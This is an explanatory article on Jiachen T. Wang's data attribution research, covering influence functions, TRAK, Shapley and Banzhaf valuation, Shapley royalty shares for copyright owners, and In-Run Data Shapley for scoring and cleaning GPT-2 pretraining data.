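# Jiachen T. Wang on data attribution and AI accountability

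## What Wang wants data attribution to do, and how influence is scored

Data attribution scores each piece of training data by its effect on a machine-learning model's behavior. A piece can be a single document or image, or everything one publisher supplied. The effect can be on one paragraph the model wrote, or on its accuracy over a whole test. People who use the scores to measure the data's worth, for instance to pay its owners, usually call the work data valuation. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) traces the recent surge of work to 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied a tool from robust statistics to deep learning.

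Jiachen (Tianhao) Wang, a co-author but not a lead author of that survey, worked on data valuation in 2020 as a remote visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley, and began a doctorate at Princeton University in 2021. Wang's CV of November 2025 also lists a student research post at Google Research, on data for the Gemini models, from March 2025 to May 2026. In 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave one of Wang's attribution papers an honourable mention, making it one of six papers recognised from more than 11,000 submissions. In January 2026 Wang's homepage still listed Wang as a final-year candidate on the job market, and DBLP's publication list *Jiachen T. Wang*, updated that month, included no thesis. No thesis or new post seems to have become public since.

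### The stated aims

The reasons Wang gives for wanting such scores change little from one paper to the next, but only some of them come with experiments.

Finding bad data has the most direct support. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, point out that text scraped from the internet includes low-quality and harmful material, which wastes computation and can bias a model's outputs. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, scores the training data while the model trains. When they deleted everything with a negative score and trained again, the second model learned faster. This is good evidence that the method finds low-quality text but much weaker evidence that it finds harmful text, because the test measured how well the model predicted a held-out sample, and a model can predict better without becoming less biased.

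Wang returned to the theme in *Advancing Data Selection for Foundation Models*, a December 2024 NeurIPS tutorial with Ruoxi Jia and Ludwig Schmidt. In the abstract, attribution is one way to choose training data, alongside methods that look for diversity and methods that directly optimise the final model's performance. Wang writes in the CV that Google has integrated In-Run Data Shapley into its data work for frontier models, but gives no figures.

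*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers pay royalties to copyright owners in proportion to how much each owner's data contributed to an output. In experiments with paintings, logos and text, the largest share generally went to the owner whose work the output resembled. Experiments of this kind can't show whether the split is fair or would settle a lawsuit.

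So far, transparency and accountability are mostly motivations for Wang's work. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) mentions both at the start, along with copyright debates and fair compensation in data marketplaces. The findings it lists are about the training process, such as the stages at which data most affects the final model. But its method, data value embedding, does let someone trace a new output back to the training data after training is over, which an auditor would need to do.

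According to Wang, PISTIS, an EU-funded project that develops marketplaces for trading data, used a 2023 technical note by Wang and Jia in its design. This suggests that engineers found the formula usable, but it doesn't show whether the resulting prices are sound. Wang's longest list of aims is in the abstract of a February 2025 talk in Chicago, UChicago CS's *Fueling Responsible AI with Data Attribution* (2025), which adds privacy, safety and the explanation of predictions. The abstract gives no example of a safety use.

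### Training, loss and gradient

A language model is, in effect, a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Pythia-410M, which Wang and co-authors used in both the copyright paper and the data value embedding paper, has 410 million of them. The formula takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

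Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each example there is a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that records how the loss on the example changes as that parameter changes. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

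Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, $\ell(\theta_t, z)$ is the loss on example $z$, $\nabla$ is the gradient, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are normally random, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, which complicates attribution.

Comparing gradients gives a rough idea of how much a training document influenced the output someone wants to trace, called the query example. If the document's gradient points in much the same direction as the query example's gradient, a training step on the document also lowers the loss on the query example. Influence functions, TRAK and both of Wang's newer methods build on this kind of comparison.

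### Removing one example

The oldest way to score a piece of data is to take it out, train again and see what has changed. To write this down one needs a utility, meaning a number $v(S)$ for how well a model trained on the set of data $S$ does some chosen thing. If $N$ is the full set of sources, the leave-one-out score of source $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The leave-one-out score is the right one for someone who already has all the other data and wants to know what they would lose without this piece. It requires one extra training run for every piece. Wang and colleagues needed about four days on one graphics processor to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At that rate, scoring a thousand sources would take about eleven years of processor time. The scores may still be impossible to interpret, because the effect of one document can be smaller than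 the difference between two runs on identical data.

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out score from the finished model, with no retraining. The idea is to ask what would happen if the weight of one example $z$ in the training loss fell very slightly, and then to extrapolate to removing it altogether. If training has reached the bottom of the loss, the gradients of all $n$ examples cancel out. Taking $z$ away leaves a small imbalance, and the parameters have to move to a new lowest point. The estimated rise in the loss on the query example $z_q$ is

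$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the finished parameters and $H$ for the Hessian, a square table of how each entry of the overall gradient changes as each parameter changes. Reading from the right, the gradient of $z$ is the imbalance, the inverse of the Hessian turns it into a movement of the parameters, and the gradient of the query turns that movement into a change of loss.

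A one-parameter model shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose the model is a single number trained to be as close as possible to 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared distance as the loss. Training gives the mean, 5. Without the 9, the mean is 3, so the true change is −2, while the formula gives (5 − 9)/3, or about −1.33. The estimate is a third too small with three examples, but would be off by only 0.1% with a thousand.

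The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither holds for large neural networks. Deng and colleagues explain that, as a result, the scores are sensitive to the size of the model and to its training settings. A 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and co-authors found that in practice influence functions track a different quantity, something like leave-one-out with a constraint on the model's predictions. The full Hessian is also too large to work with directly, since it has about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries for a model with 410 million parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations of it, and it is unclear whether the resulting scores still estimate leave-one-out. Wang and colleagues also object that, because the formula uses only the final model, two identical documents get identical scores even if one came at the start of training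 and the other at the very end.

Sung Min Park and co-authors published TRAK in 2023 as a less compute-intensive substitute for datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on different subsets of the data and fits a regression to the results. Deng and colleagues class TRAK with influence functions because the calculations are similar.

1. Choose the behaviour to explain. TRAK uses $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
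2. Treat this quantity as a straight-line function of the parameters near their final values. The network then behaves like a linear model, with the gradient of each example as its list of features.
3. Compress the gradients by multiplying them with a random matrix. In one of the original experiments, lists of about 300 million numbers shrank to 4,000.
4. Compute the score of training example $i$ as $\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$. Here $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients of the query and of the example, $\Phi$ stacks those of the whole training set, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the right answer on example $i$. Examples that the model already gets right count for little.
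5. Repeat with several models, average the part with the gradients and the part with the probabilities separately, and multiply the two averages.

TRAK is therefore suited to roughly the same question as leave-one-out. The compression makes the matrix small enough to invert directly, so most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every training example and training the extra models. Wang and colleagues judged TRAK too computationally demanding for their GPT-2 run and left it out of the comparison. This seems to reflect the computing resources they had more than a limit of the method, since Deng and colleagues list a 2024 project that used four models to apply TRAK to 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

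### Sharing the credit

Wang's main complaint about leave-one-out is that it undervalues duplicated data. In the copyright paper, Wang and colleagues describe two owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data hardly changes the model because the other's remains, so both owners score close to zero and neither gets a royalty, even though the model depends on their data.

For example, suppose owners A and B hold identical data worth 6, and owner C holds different data that adds 4 to whatever is already there. Together, the data is worth 10. Removing either A's or B's data alone leaves the total at 10, while removing C's lowers it to 6. The leave-one-out scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 4, so 6 of the 10 is credited to no one.

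The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, looks at every group that an owner could join, including the empty one. For $n$ owners the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ that does not contain owner $i$, and the bracket at the end is what $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the group's weight, where $|S|$ is the number of owners in the group and $n!$ means 1 × 2 × … × $n$. Weighting in this way comes to the same thing as averaging over all groups of one size, and then averaging the results over the sizes. For A there are four groups to consider:

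| Group that A joins | Worth without A | Worth with A | What A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A adds 6 on its own. When it joins one other owner, it adds 0 if that owner is B and 6 if it is C, for an average of 3. It adds 0 when it joins both. A's score is the average of 6, 3 and 0, which is 3. B also gets 3 by the same calculation. C adds 4 to every group, so it gets 4, and the three scores total 10.

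The right set of scores depends on what they are for. A developer who has already signed B's licence and is deciding whether to renew A's should use the score of zero. A collecting society with 10 to distribute would find the scores of 3, 3 and 4 more useful.

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation if every group needs its own training run. Ten owners make 1,024 groups, about as many runs as leave-one-out needs for a thousand owners, and thirty owners make more than a billion. Sampling some of the groups helps, but still means training many models. Wang and colleagues add that retraining measures what a source contributes on average to models of a certain kind, while people usually want to know what it contributed to the one model a company has trained and released.

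### The argument from uniqueness

Shapley's rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: a source that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same to every group get the same score, as A and B do.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of two others, so are the scores. The score for a whole test set is then the sum of the scores for its questions.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full set, here 10.

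Leave-one-out meets the first three conditions but not the last. Only Shapley's rule meets all four, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give for preferring it. In their view, this removes the doubt about which framework to use, which influence functions and datamodels do not.

The proof, however, takes the utility as given. In the example with three owners, the utility was the model's quality. Suppose it were revenue instead, and customers paid 10 for a model of full quality and nothing for anything less. The model would then earn money only if it were trained on C's data together with A's or B's. The Shapley values would be 1.67 for A, 1.67 for B and 6.67 for C, so C's share would rise from 40% to two thirds with the same data and the same axioms. The uniqueness result settles how to divide a utility once the parties have agreed on one, but in a dispute over money they may well disagree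 about which utility to use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the copyright paper. They would like to divide revenue, but nobody knows what a model trained on some other combination of data would have earned, so they use the logarithm of the model's probability of generating the output as a stand-in.

The efficiency axiom is also open to dispute. Yongchan Kwon and James Zou have argued that many applications of machine learning do not need it. Dropping it admits a family of rules called semivalues, which includes leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value gives every group equal weight, and Wang and Jia themselves recommended it in 2023 because its scores are steadier when training is random. In the revenue example it yields 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, or shares of 20%, 20% and 60%. The axiom matters little for royalties, since any set of positive scores adds up to 100% once divided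 by its total. Wang and colleagues concede that efficiency "loses meaning when considering ratios" and suggest semivalues as an alternative.

A fair division of credit is not necessarily a good guide to choosing data. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied when Shapley scores work for data selection and when they may not, and proposed a heuristic for predicting this. The example of the three owners shows one way selection by score can fail. If the data that A and B share is worth 10 instead of 6, the Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. A developer who can afford two sources and picks the two highest scores buys the same data twice and gets a model worth 10. Buying from A and C would have given a model worth 14.

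## Paying copyright owners by their contribution to an output

The copyright paper is Wang's most concrete proposal about money. Wang and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on the work of several copyright owners and sells one of the model's outputs, such as a painting. They then ask how likely the same painting would have been if the company had trained on only some of the owners' work. The utility of a group of owners $S$ is

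$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x \mid Q)}{p_{\emptyset}(x \mid Q)}.$$

Here $x$ is the output, $Q$ is the user's prompt, $p_S$ is the probability of the output under a model trained with the group's data, and $p_\emptyset$ is its probability under a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain material. Because training is random, the utility is, strictly speaking, an average over repeated training runs.

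Each owner's Shapley value is calculated from these utilities. An owner whose data made the output less likely can have a negative value, which Wang and colleagues replace with zero. They then divide each value by the total to get the owner's "Shapley royalty share". An owner with a share of 0.3 would get 30 cents of every dollar set aside for royalties.

Suppose the baseline model produces a certain slogan once in 1,000 tries. With A's data it does so 8 times, with B's data twice, and with both 16 times. A's data multiplies the probability by eight with or without B's, and B's data doubles it. In base-2 logarithms, A adds 3 and B adds 1, so A gets 75% and B gets 25%. If the utility were the probability itself, the same calculation would give A 70% and B 30%. The Shapley axioms don't favour either version. Wang and colleagues chose the logarithm because many generative models learn by maximising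 it.

### Tests on paintings, logos and text

In the first test, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt stood in for copyright owners. Wang and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks, leaving out the four painters. They then fine-tuned this model on different combinations of the four. The second test used the same design with logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The method matched images to the right owner, and when a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the shares reflected the painters in the blend.

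These tests were easier than a real dispute would be. Every training picture had a caption naming its painter or brand, so a prompt with the same name clearly matched one owner's data. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast set of captioned web images, which almost certainly included famous works by all four painters. The baseline therefore already included their work, and the scores measured only what further training on it added.

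The image probabilities, too, are probably closer to measures of resemblance than to true probabilities. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, which does not directly give the probability of the finished picture. Wang and colleagues estimated it by running the process 20 times and averaging how probable the picture was given the last step of each run. With so few runs, the average depends almost entirely on whichever generated image comes closest to the picture.

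This difficulty does not arise with text, because a language model gives an exact probability for every word. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on ordinary web pages and then fine-tuned it on combinations of five parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. The table shows how the five parts, treated as copyright "owners", scored on four kinds of passage.

| Passage | Result |
|---|---|
| A medical abstract about walking on a treadmill | PubMed Abstracts highest, PubMed Central also high, Wikipedia slightly positive, EuroParl negative |
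| A Swedish speech to the European Parliament | EuroParl high, the others close to zero |
| Stack Exchange posts, many with code | GitHub highest |
| Simple maths problems | Wikipedia positive, the others very low or negative |

The ranking is sensible in each case. The text tests used passages from existing collections, though, so they show that the scores can find related data but not that they can trace text the model wrote.

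### How much money is due

Dividing by the total discards the size of the scores. Four owners get 25% each whether their Shapley values are all 0.01 or all 10. If the values use natural logarithms, the owners' data made the output about 4% more likely in the first case and more than 10<sup>17</sup> times more likely in the second. The shares alone therefore can't be used to work out how much money is due.

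In the logo test, Wang and colleagues asked for a DHL logo, which none of the four owners had supplied, and the shares came out nearly equal. They find this reassuring because no owner gets a disproportionate amount, but the rule would still divide any royalties from that logo among four companies that had nothing to do with it.

The near-equal shares may also partly result from averaging over 20 images. When all the scores are close to zero, the shares can vary widely from one image to the next. Scores of 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 would give the first owner everything. If a different owner scored highest each time, the average could still be about 25% each. In the maths example, where only Wikipedia had a clearly positive score, the rule would give Wikipedia most or all of the royalty.

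The total before division measures how much the owners' data mattered, and a contract could tie the size of the royalty pool to it. In the paper, the developer decides what fraction of the revenue to pass on. Wang and colleagues also sketch a more principled approach, which treats the developer as another player in the game and assumes that no group can produce anything without the developer.

In the earlier example, A and B hold identical data worth 6 and C adds 4. With the developer in the game, the Shapley values are 6 for the developer, 2 for C, and 1 each for A and B. The developer gets the most because every group needs it, while A and B can replace each other. When Wang and colleagues tried this on paintings in Van Gogh's style and logos like Sprite's, the developer's share was far above any owner's. The assumption that nothing works without the developer largely guarantees this result,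 though they say it matches intuition. Adding the developer also doesn't solve the problem of scale, because the developer's fraction would be the same if every score were a thousand times smaller.

### The cost of retraining

The scheme requires a separate model for every combination of owners, including the one with no owners, so four owners require 16 models, five require 32, and twenty would require 1,048,576. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation for the image tests by using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners who each have enough data to change the model noticeably.

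Once the models are trained, they can score any number of outputs, but every output has to go through all of them. With four owners there are 16 models, so at 20 runs per model, scoring one image takes 320 runs. A service with millions of sales a day could score a random sample, average the shares and multiply by the day's income. The result is correct on average if prices don't vary with the shares, as with a flat fee. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of models, and a developer would have to retrain them all for each new release. Wang and colleagues point to In-Run Data Shapley as one way to avoid this.

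### Unstable scores and the Banzhaf value

Two training runs on the same data can produce scores different enough to change the order of the owners. Wang and Jia (2022) tested this in *Data Banzhaf* (presented at AISTATS 2023) by scoring 20 photographs, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The average Spearman correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

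The difference comes from the weights. With 20 owners, the Shapley value gives the group of all 19 other owners as much weight as the 92,378 groups of nine combined. An error in measuring that group's utility therefore changes the score by a twentieth of the error. The Banzhaf value weights all 524,288 groups equally, so an error in any one measurement has little effect on the score.

Wang and Jia define a semivalue's safety margin for two owners, one of whom contributes more than the other by at least a fixed amount on average at every group size. The margin is the smallest overall disturbance to the utilities that could reverse or erase their order. Wang and Jia proved that no semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. With 20 owners, their formulas give about 13 for Shapley and 512 for Banzhaf, relative to 1 for leave-one-out. With four owners, they give 1.9 for Shapley and 2 for Banzhaf,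 so by this measure, switching from Shapley to Banzhaf would do almost nothing for a royalty scheme as small as the ones in the copyright paper.

Wang and colleagues say in that paper that training noise has a minimal effect when each owner contributes a whole collection rather than a single example, though very small collections may still get noisy shares. This is plausible, but averaging over 20 outputs doesn't test it. A test would require retraining the models to see whether the shares change. Even the owner of a large collection could have an unstable share of an output that has little to do with anyone's data.

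A stable ranking can also be wrong. Wang and Jia used several kinds of score to look for mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. Banzhaf scores did better than Shapley scores on eight of them, tied on one and did worse on four. On a fraud dataset, Shapley had an F1 score of 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47, where F1 combines the share of mislabelled examples that were found with the share of flagged examples that were in fact mislabelled.

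The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. One can train models on random groups of owners' data, then subtract the average utility of the groups without a given owner from the average utility of the groups with that owner. Each model helps to score every owner. Wang and Jia show that Banzhaf is the only semivalue that allows this simple form of reuse.

The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the amount being divided. Suppose three owners' data is worth 1 together, and nothing if any of it is missing. Each owner makes a difference in only one of the four groups they could join, so Banzhaf gives each of them 1/4 and leaves a quarter unpaid, while Shapley gives each of them 1/3. With ten such owners, Banzhaf would leave about 98% unpaid. The total can also exceed the amount available. In the earlier example where customers paid only for a model of full quality, the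 Banzhaf values of 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 added up to 12.5, but there was only 10 to pay. Both problems would arise in a contract that treats the scores themselves as amounts owed, but not with royalty shares.

### Gaming and leakage

The royalty scheme assumes that owners are honest. Wang and colleagues warn that an owner could pad a collection with other people's images or AI-generated ones, or submit copies of the same data. Copying can raise an owner's share. In the example with A, B and C, A and B start with 30% each and C with 40%. If A registers the same data again under a second name, three claimants split the 60% that A and B used to share. A's two accounts then collect 40% and B's share falls to 20%.

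In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Xinhe Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to contributed data could raise a dishonest provider's compensation to between 185% and 643% of what it would otherwise have been. Jiachen Wang is not an author of that paper. The payment rule in these experiments gave a fixed amount for each of the most influential training examples. The effect on Shapley royalty shares could be larger or smaller, but any scheme that pays by measured influence gives people a reason to try to manipulate the measurement.

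Publishing the scores creates a privacy risk, because each owner's score depends on everyone else's data. Jiachen Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this risk in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (NeurIPS 2023), for a simple classifier that labels an example by its nearest neighbours. They tried to infer from the scores whether a particular record was in the dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored above 0.7 on two of nine datasets, but was mostly only slightly better than guessing. They then designed a variant of the score that depends on a few simple counts, so that adding random noise to the counts can give a formal privacy guarantee. The risk is most serious when the owners are private individuals, such as patients selling medical records. When they are a handful of publishers with public contracts, their participation is usually already known.

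### What data deals look like now

Few people who create data receive royalties. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper with Wang as fifth of seven authors, covers 73 publicly reported data deals. The known amounts total $677.3 million, but 57 of the deals disclosed no amount. Six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those six had a public figure, $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024, and Jia and colleagues report that none of it went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

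They conclude that documented royalties to creators round to zero. This is correct for the disclosed money, but the five other revenue-sharing deals could be worth much more than $2,500. They also acknowledge that their list probably misses many private agreements and overrepresents large, English-language and American deals.

Jia and colleagues propose an exchange, EDVEX, that would match datasets to tasks, estimate their value and record where data came from. The exchange would use small trial runs to predict how much a bundle of datasets could improve a model. Developers could use these predictions to bid for the bundle, and the contributors would divide the proceeds by something like the Shapley value. Unlike the royalty share, this at least includes a way to set the total. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the related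 idea of pricing data by its estimated value. In its experiments, this raised both sellers' earnings and the performance buyers got for their money.

Provenance records are necessary because a valuation can only credit recorded sources. If a picture agency supplies photographs without the photographers' names, even a perfect Shapley calculation will assign the credit to the agency. Such gaps are common. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information. The records would also have to show what happened to the data after it was supplied, since a developer may filter out much of a collection before training. Jia and colleagues argue that missing records and poor pay make each other worse. Creators whose names are missing have little bargaining power and end up with a one-off payment or nothing, which gives them no reason to maintain the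 records. EDVEX has no pilot, and Jia and colleagues describe the feasibility of its main parts as an open research problem.

Some real marketplaces put a value on data. Wang says that one project, PISTIS, used the 2023 note. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, PISTIS has three approaches to valuing data, based on what the data cost to produce, what value it adds and what comparable data sells for. A Shapley calculation could help estimate the added value, but no public account apart from Wang's seems to connect PISTIS with the note.

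Payment by Shapley value has gone further in AI search, where the system looks up sources while it answers. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), the start-up Parallel recently launched Index, which aims to pay publishers by the estimated Shapley value of their work when AI agents use it. Measuring a source's contribution is much easier here than in model training, because one can remove the source and generate the answer again without retraining anything. But *MaxShapley* (2025), which proposes a similar division of a fixed budget, identifies the lack of a payment channel between search companies and publishers as a primary challenge.

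Technical problems also remain for training data. *Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls for paying data providers according to their measurable contributions to outputs instead of through one-time licences. In the accompanying slides, *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, Gengrui Zhang lists what is still missing, including estimates of influence that need less computation, contracts that outsiders can audit, and rules on each side's rights. Zhang also asks for methods that follow data through every stage of training. The copyright paper's experiments credit owners only for fine-tuning. They don't cover distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, so an owner's work can influence a model whose developer never had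 a copy of it.

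## Scoring training data during a GPT-2 pretraining run

A developer can retrain a model on every combination of four painters' work, but pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, uses too many texts for this. In-Run Data Shapley instead scores each text's contribution to one actual run, with its particular starting parameters and order of batches. The scores therefore describe the model that run produced, not an average over many possible models.

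Using a single run also avoids having to decide whether to change the learning rate and batch size when retraining on less data. Good settings depend on the amount of data, and Wang and colleagues point out that this decision can change the scores significantly. They also concede that judging the general quality of data requires scores that don't depend on one run's random seed, although data cleaning is one of the main uses they test.

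### One update at a time

Suppose a training step had used only some of the texts in its batch, the group $S$. The utility of $S$ is the amount by which this smaller update would have lowered the loss on the query example:

$$v_t(S) = \ell(\theta_t, z_q) - \ell\Bigl(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; z_q\Bigr).$$

As before, $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $z_q$ the query example. A positive utility means the group helped. Wang and colleagues write their formulas with the opposite sign, but in their experiments a positive score means the data helped.

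A batch of 16 texts contains 65,536 possible groups, too many to try at every step. But each update is small, and over a short distance the loss changes almost in a straight line. In a straight-line approximation, a text lowers the loss by the same amount whichever group it joins, so this amount is its Shapley value for the step:

$$\phi_t(z) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

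The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and summing the results. A text outside the batch scores zero for that step. By the linearity axiom, a text's score for the whole run is the sum of its step scores, and the scores of all the texts add up to approximately the total fall in the query's loss.

Garima Pruthi and co-authors proposed the same first-order formula in 2020 as TracIn-Ideal, but in practice they worked from a few saved copies of the model. Wang and colleagues found an efficient way to compute it at every step and showed that it is a Shapley value. If a text adds the same amount to every group, though, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value also give it the same score, so the axioms that single out the Shapley value make no difference here.

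The straight line exaggerates the benefit of similar texts in the same batch, because after one of them has moved the parameters there is less left for the others to improve. The second-order version corrects for this:

$$\phi_t(z) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_q) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^{\top} H_q \sum_{z' \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z'),$$

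where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss and $B_t$ is the batch. Take a model with one parameter, now at 1, and a query whose loss is half the parameter squared. The learning rate is 0.1, and the batch consists of two identical texts, each with a gradient of 1. The first-order score is 0.1 for each. Together, however, the texts move the parameter to 0.8, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a fall of only 0.18. The second-order formula gives each text 0.09. Either text would have scored 0.095 if it had been the only one in the batch.

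The correction applies only within a batch, and copies rarely end up in the same one. If a run trains on 320,000 texts in random batches of 16, two given copies have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of sharing a batch. When they don't, the earlier copy will often score higher because the model still has more to learn from it. Two owners of identical texts can therefore get different scores purely because of the shuffle. The scores are accurate as a record of the run but hard to defend as a basis for payment, because equal pay for equal data was one of the main reasons for choosing the Shapley value.

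The sum over steps also gives a text no credit for making later texts easier to learn from. It counts only the immediate fall in the query's loss, even though each step starts from parameters that all the earlier texts helped to produce.

### Computing the scores without separate gradients

GPT-2 small, the version that Wang and colleagues used for most of their tests, has 124 million parameters, so every gradient has 124 million entries. Ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch, using backpropagation, a single pass backwards from the loss through the layers of the network. Computing a separate gradient for each of 16 texts would take 16 passes.

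For each text and layer, though, the single pass already produces the two things needed: the layer's inputs and the output gradient, which is how much the loss changes as the layer's outputs change. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, so the gradient for any one weight is an input times an output gradient. The dot product of two texts' gradients is therefore the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients.

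Suppose a training text has inputs (1, 2) and output gradients (2, 0), and the query has inputs (3, 1) and output gradients (1, 4). The dot product of the inputs is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and that of the output gradients is 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2. Multiplying them gives 10, which is also the dot product of the two full gradients, with four entries each. At a learning rate of 0.01, the query's loss is predicted to fall by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

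Wang and colleagues call this the "ghost dot-product". They add the query to the batch and obtain the dot product of its gradient with each training text's gradient, but leave the query out when updating the parameters, so the model never learns from it. This greatly reduces the calculation in a big layer. For example, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, but only 3,840 inputs and outputs in total. Text makes the calculation more complicated because every token has its own inputs and output gradients, and the program has to combine all pairs of tokens. For long texts and small layers, Wang and colleagues suggest forming the full gradients instead.

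They measured the speed on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Training GPT-2 small | Texts per second |
|---|---|
| Without scores | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order scoring makes a run about 8% longer, or roughly eight extra hours on a four-day run. Second-order scoring more than doubles the run time. Wang and colleagues say the ghost method is over 30 times faster than the direct method, but their figures imply it is 17 times faster for first-order scores and 19 times faster for second-order scores.

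The approximation is also accurate at normal learning rates. Wang and colleagues compared the scores for one batch with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orderings of its texts. The Spearman correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest in their training run, and fell to 0.79 at 0.005. This comparison covers a single training step and doesn't test whether the scores predict what would happen if someone trained without a text.

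The main drawback is that the query has to be available before training starts. That works for a fixed test set, but a developer can't know in advance what paragraph a customer will ask for. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and approximating the scores from those, but note that the result can depend heavily on which copies are saved.

### Removing the texts that score below zero

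Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to clean training data. They trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile for 20,000 steps, with the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When they removed these texts and trained a new model with the same settings, it reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Cleaning by first-order scores gave a similar reduction. Pythia-410M also trained faster on the cleaned data.

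The saving doesn't count the 20,000 steps of the first run, so the method saves computation overall only if somebody uses the cleaned data again, perhaps for a larger model. The experiment was also small. The paper describes a sample of about 10 billion tokens, but 20,000 steps of 16 texts, each up to 1,024 tokens long, cover no more than about 330 million. Wang and colleagues put the figure at about 160 million on the project page.

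Many of the rejected texts were plainly worthless, including strings of digits, stray symbols and a large number of blank documents from PubMed Central. A simple filter would also catch the blank ones, so part of the gain may not require attribution. Other rejected texts looked normal, and Wang and colleagues think these probably scored badly because they differed from the validation set. Cleaning data this way for a general-purpose model could therefore remove good material on subjects missing from the validation set.

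In-Run Data Shapley did slightly better than one version of influence functions, the only other attribution method in this test. Wang and colleagues left out TRAK, partly because of its computing demands and partly because its original code didn't work with their type of model. The pretraining experiments therefore don't show whether In-Run Data Shapley beats TRAK.

### When choosing by Shapley value fails

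Shapley values are best suited to filtering out bad data. In *Rethinking Data Shapley*, Wang and colleagues proved that if swapping a bad example for a clean one never makes the model worse, the clean examples have the highest Shapley values, and choosing them is optimal. They then tested this with a simple classifier on data in which they had deliberately mislabeled some examples. When many labels were wrong, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values did about as well as the best of 50,000 random selections, or better. When they left the original labels unchanged, it did about as well as an average random selection and much worse than the best one.

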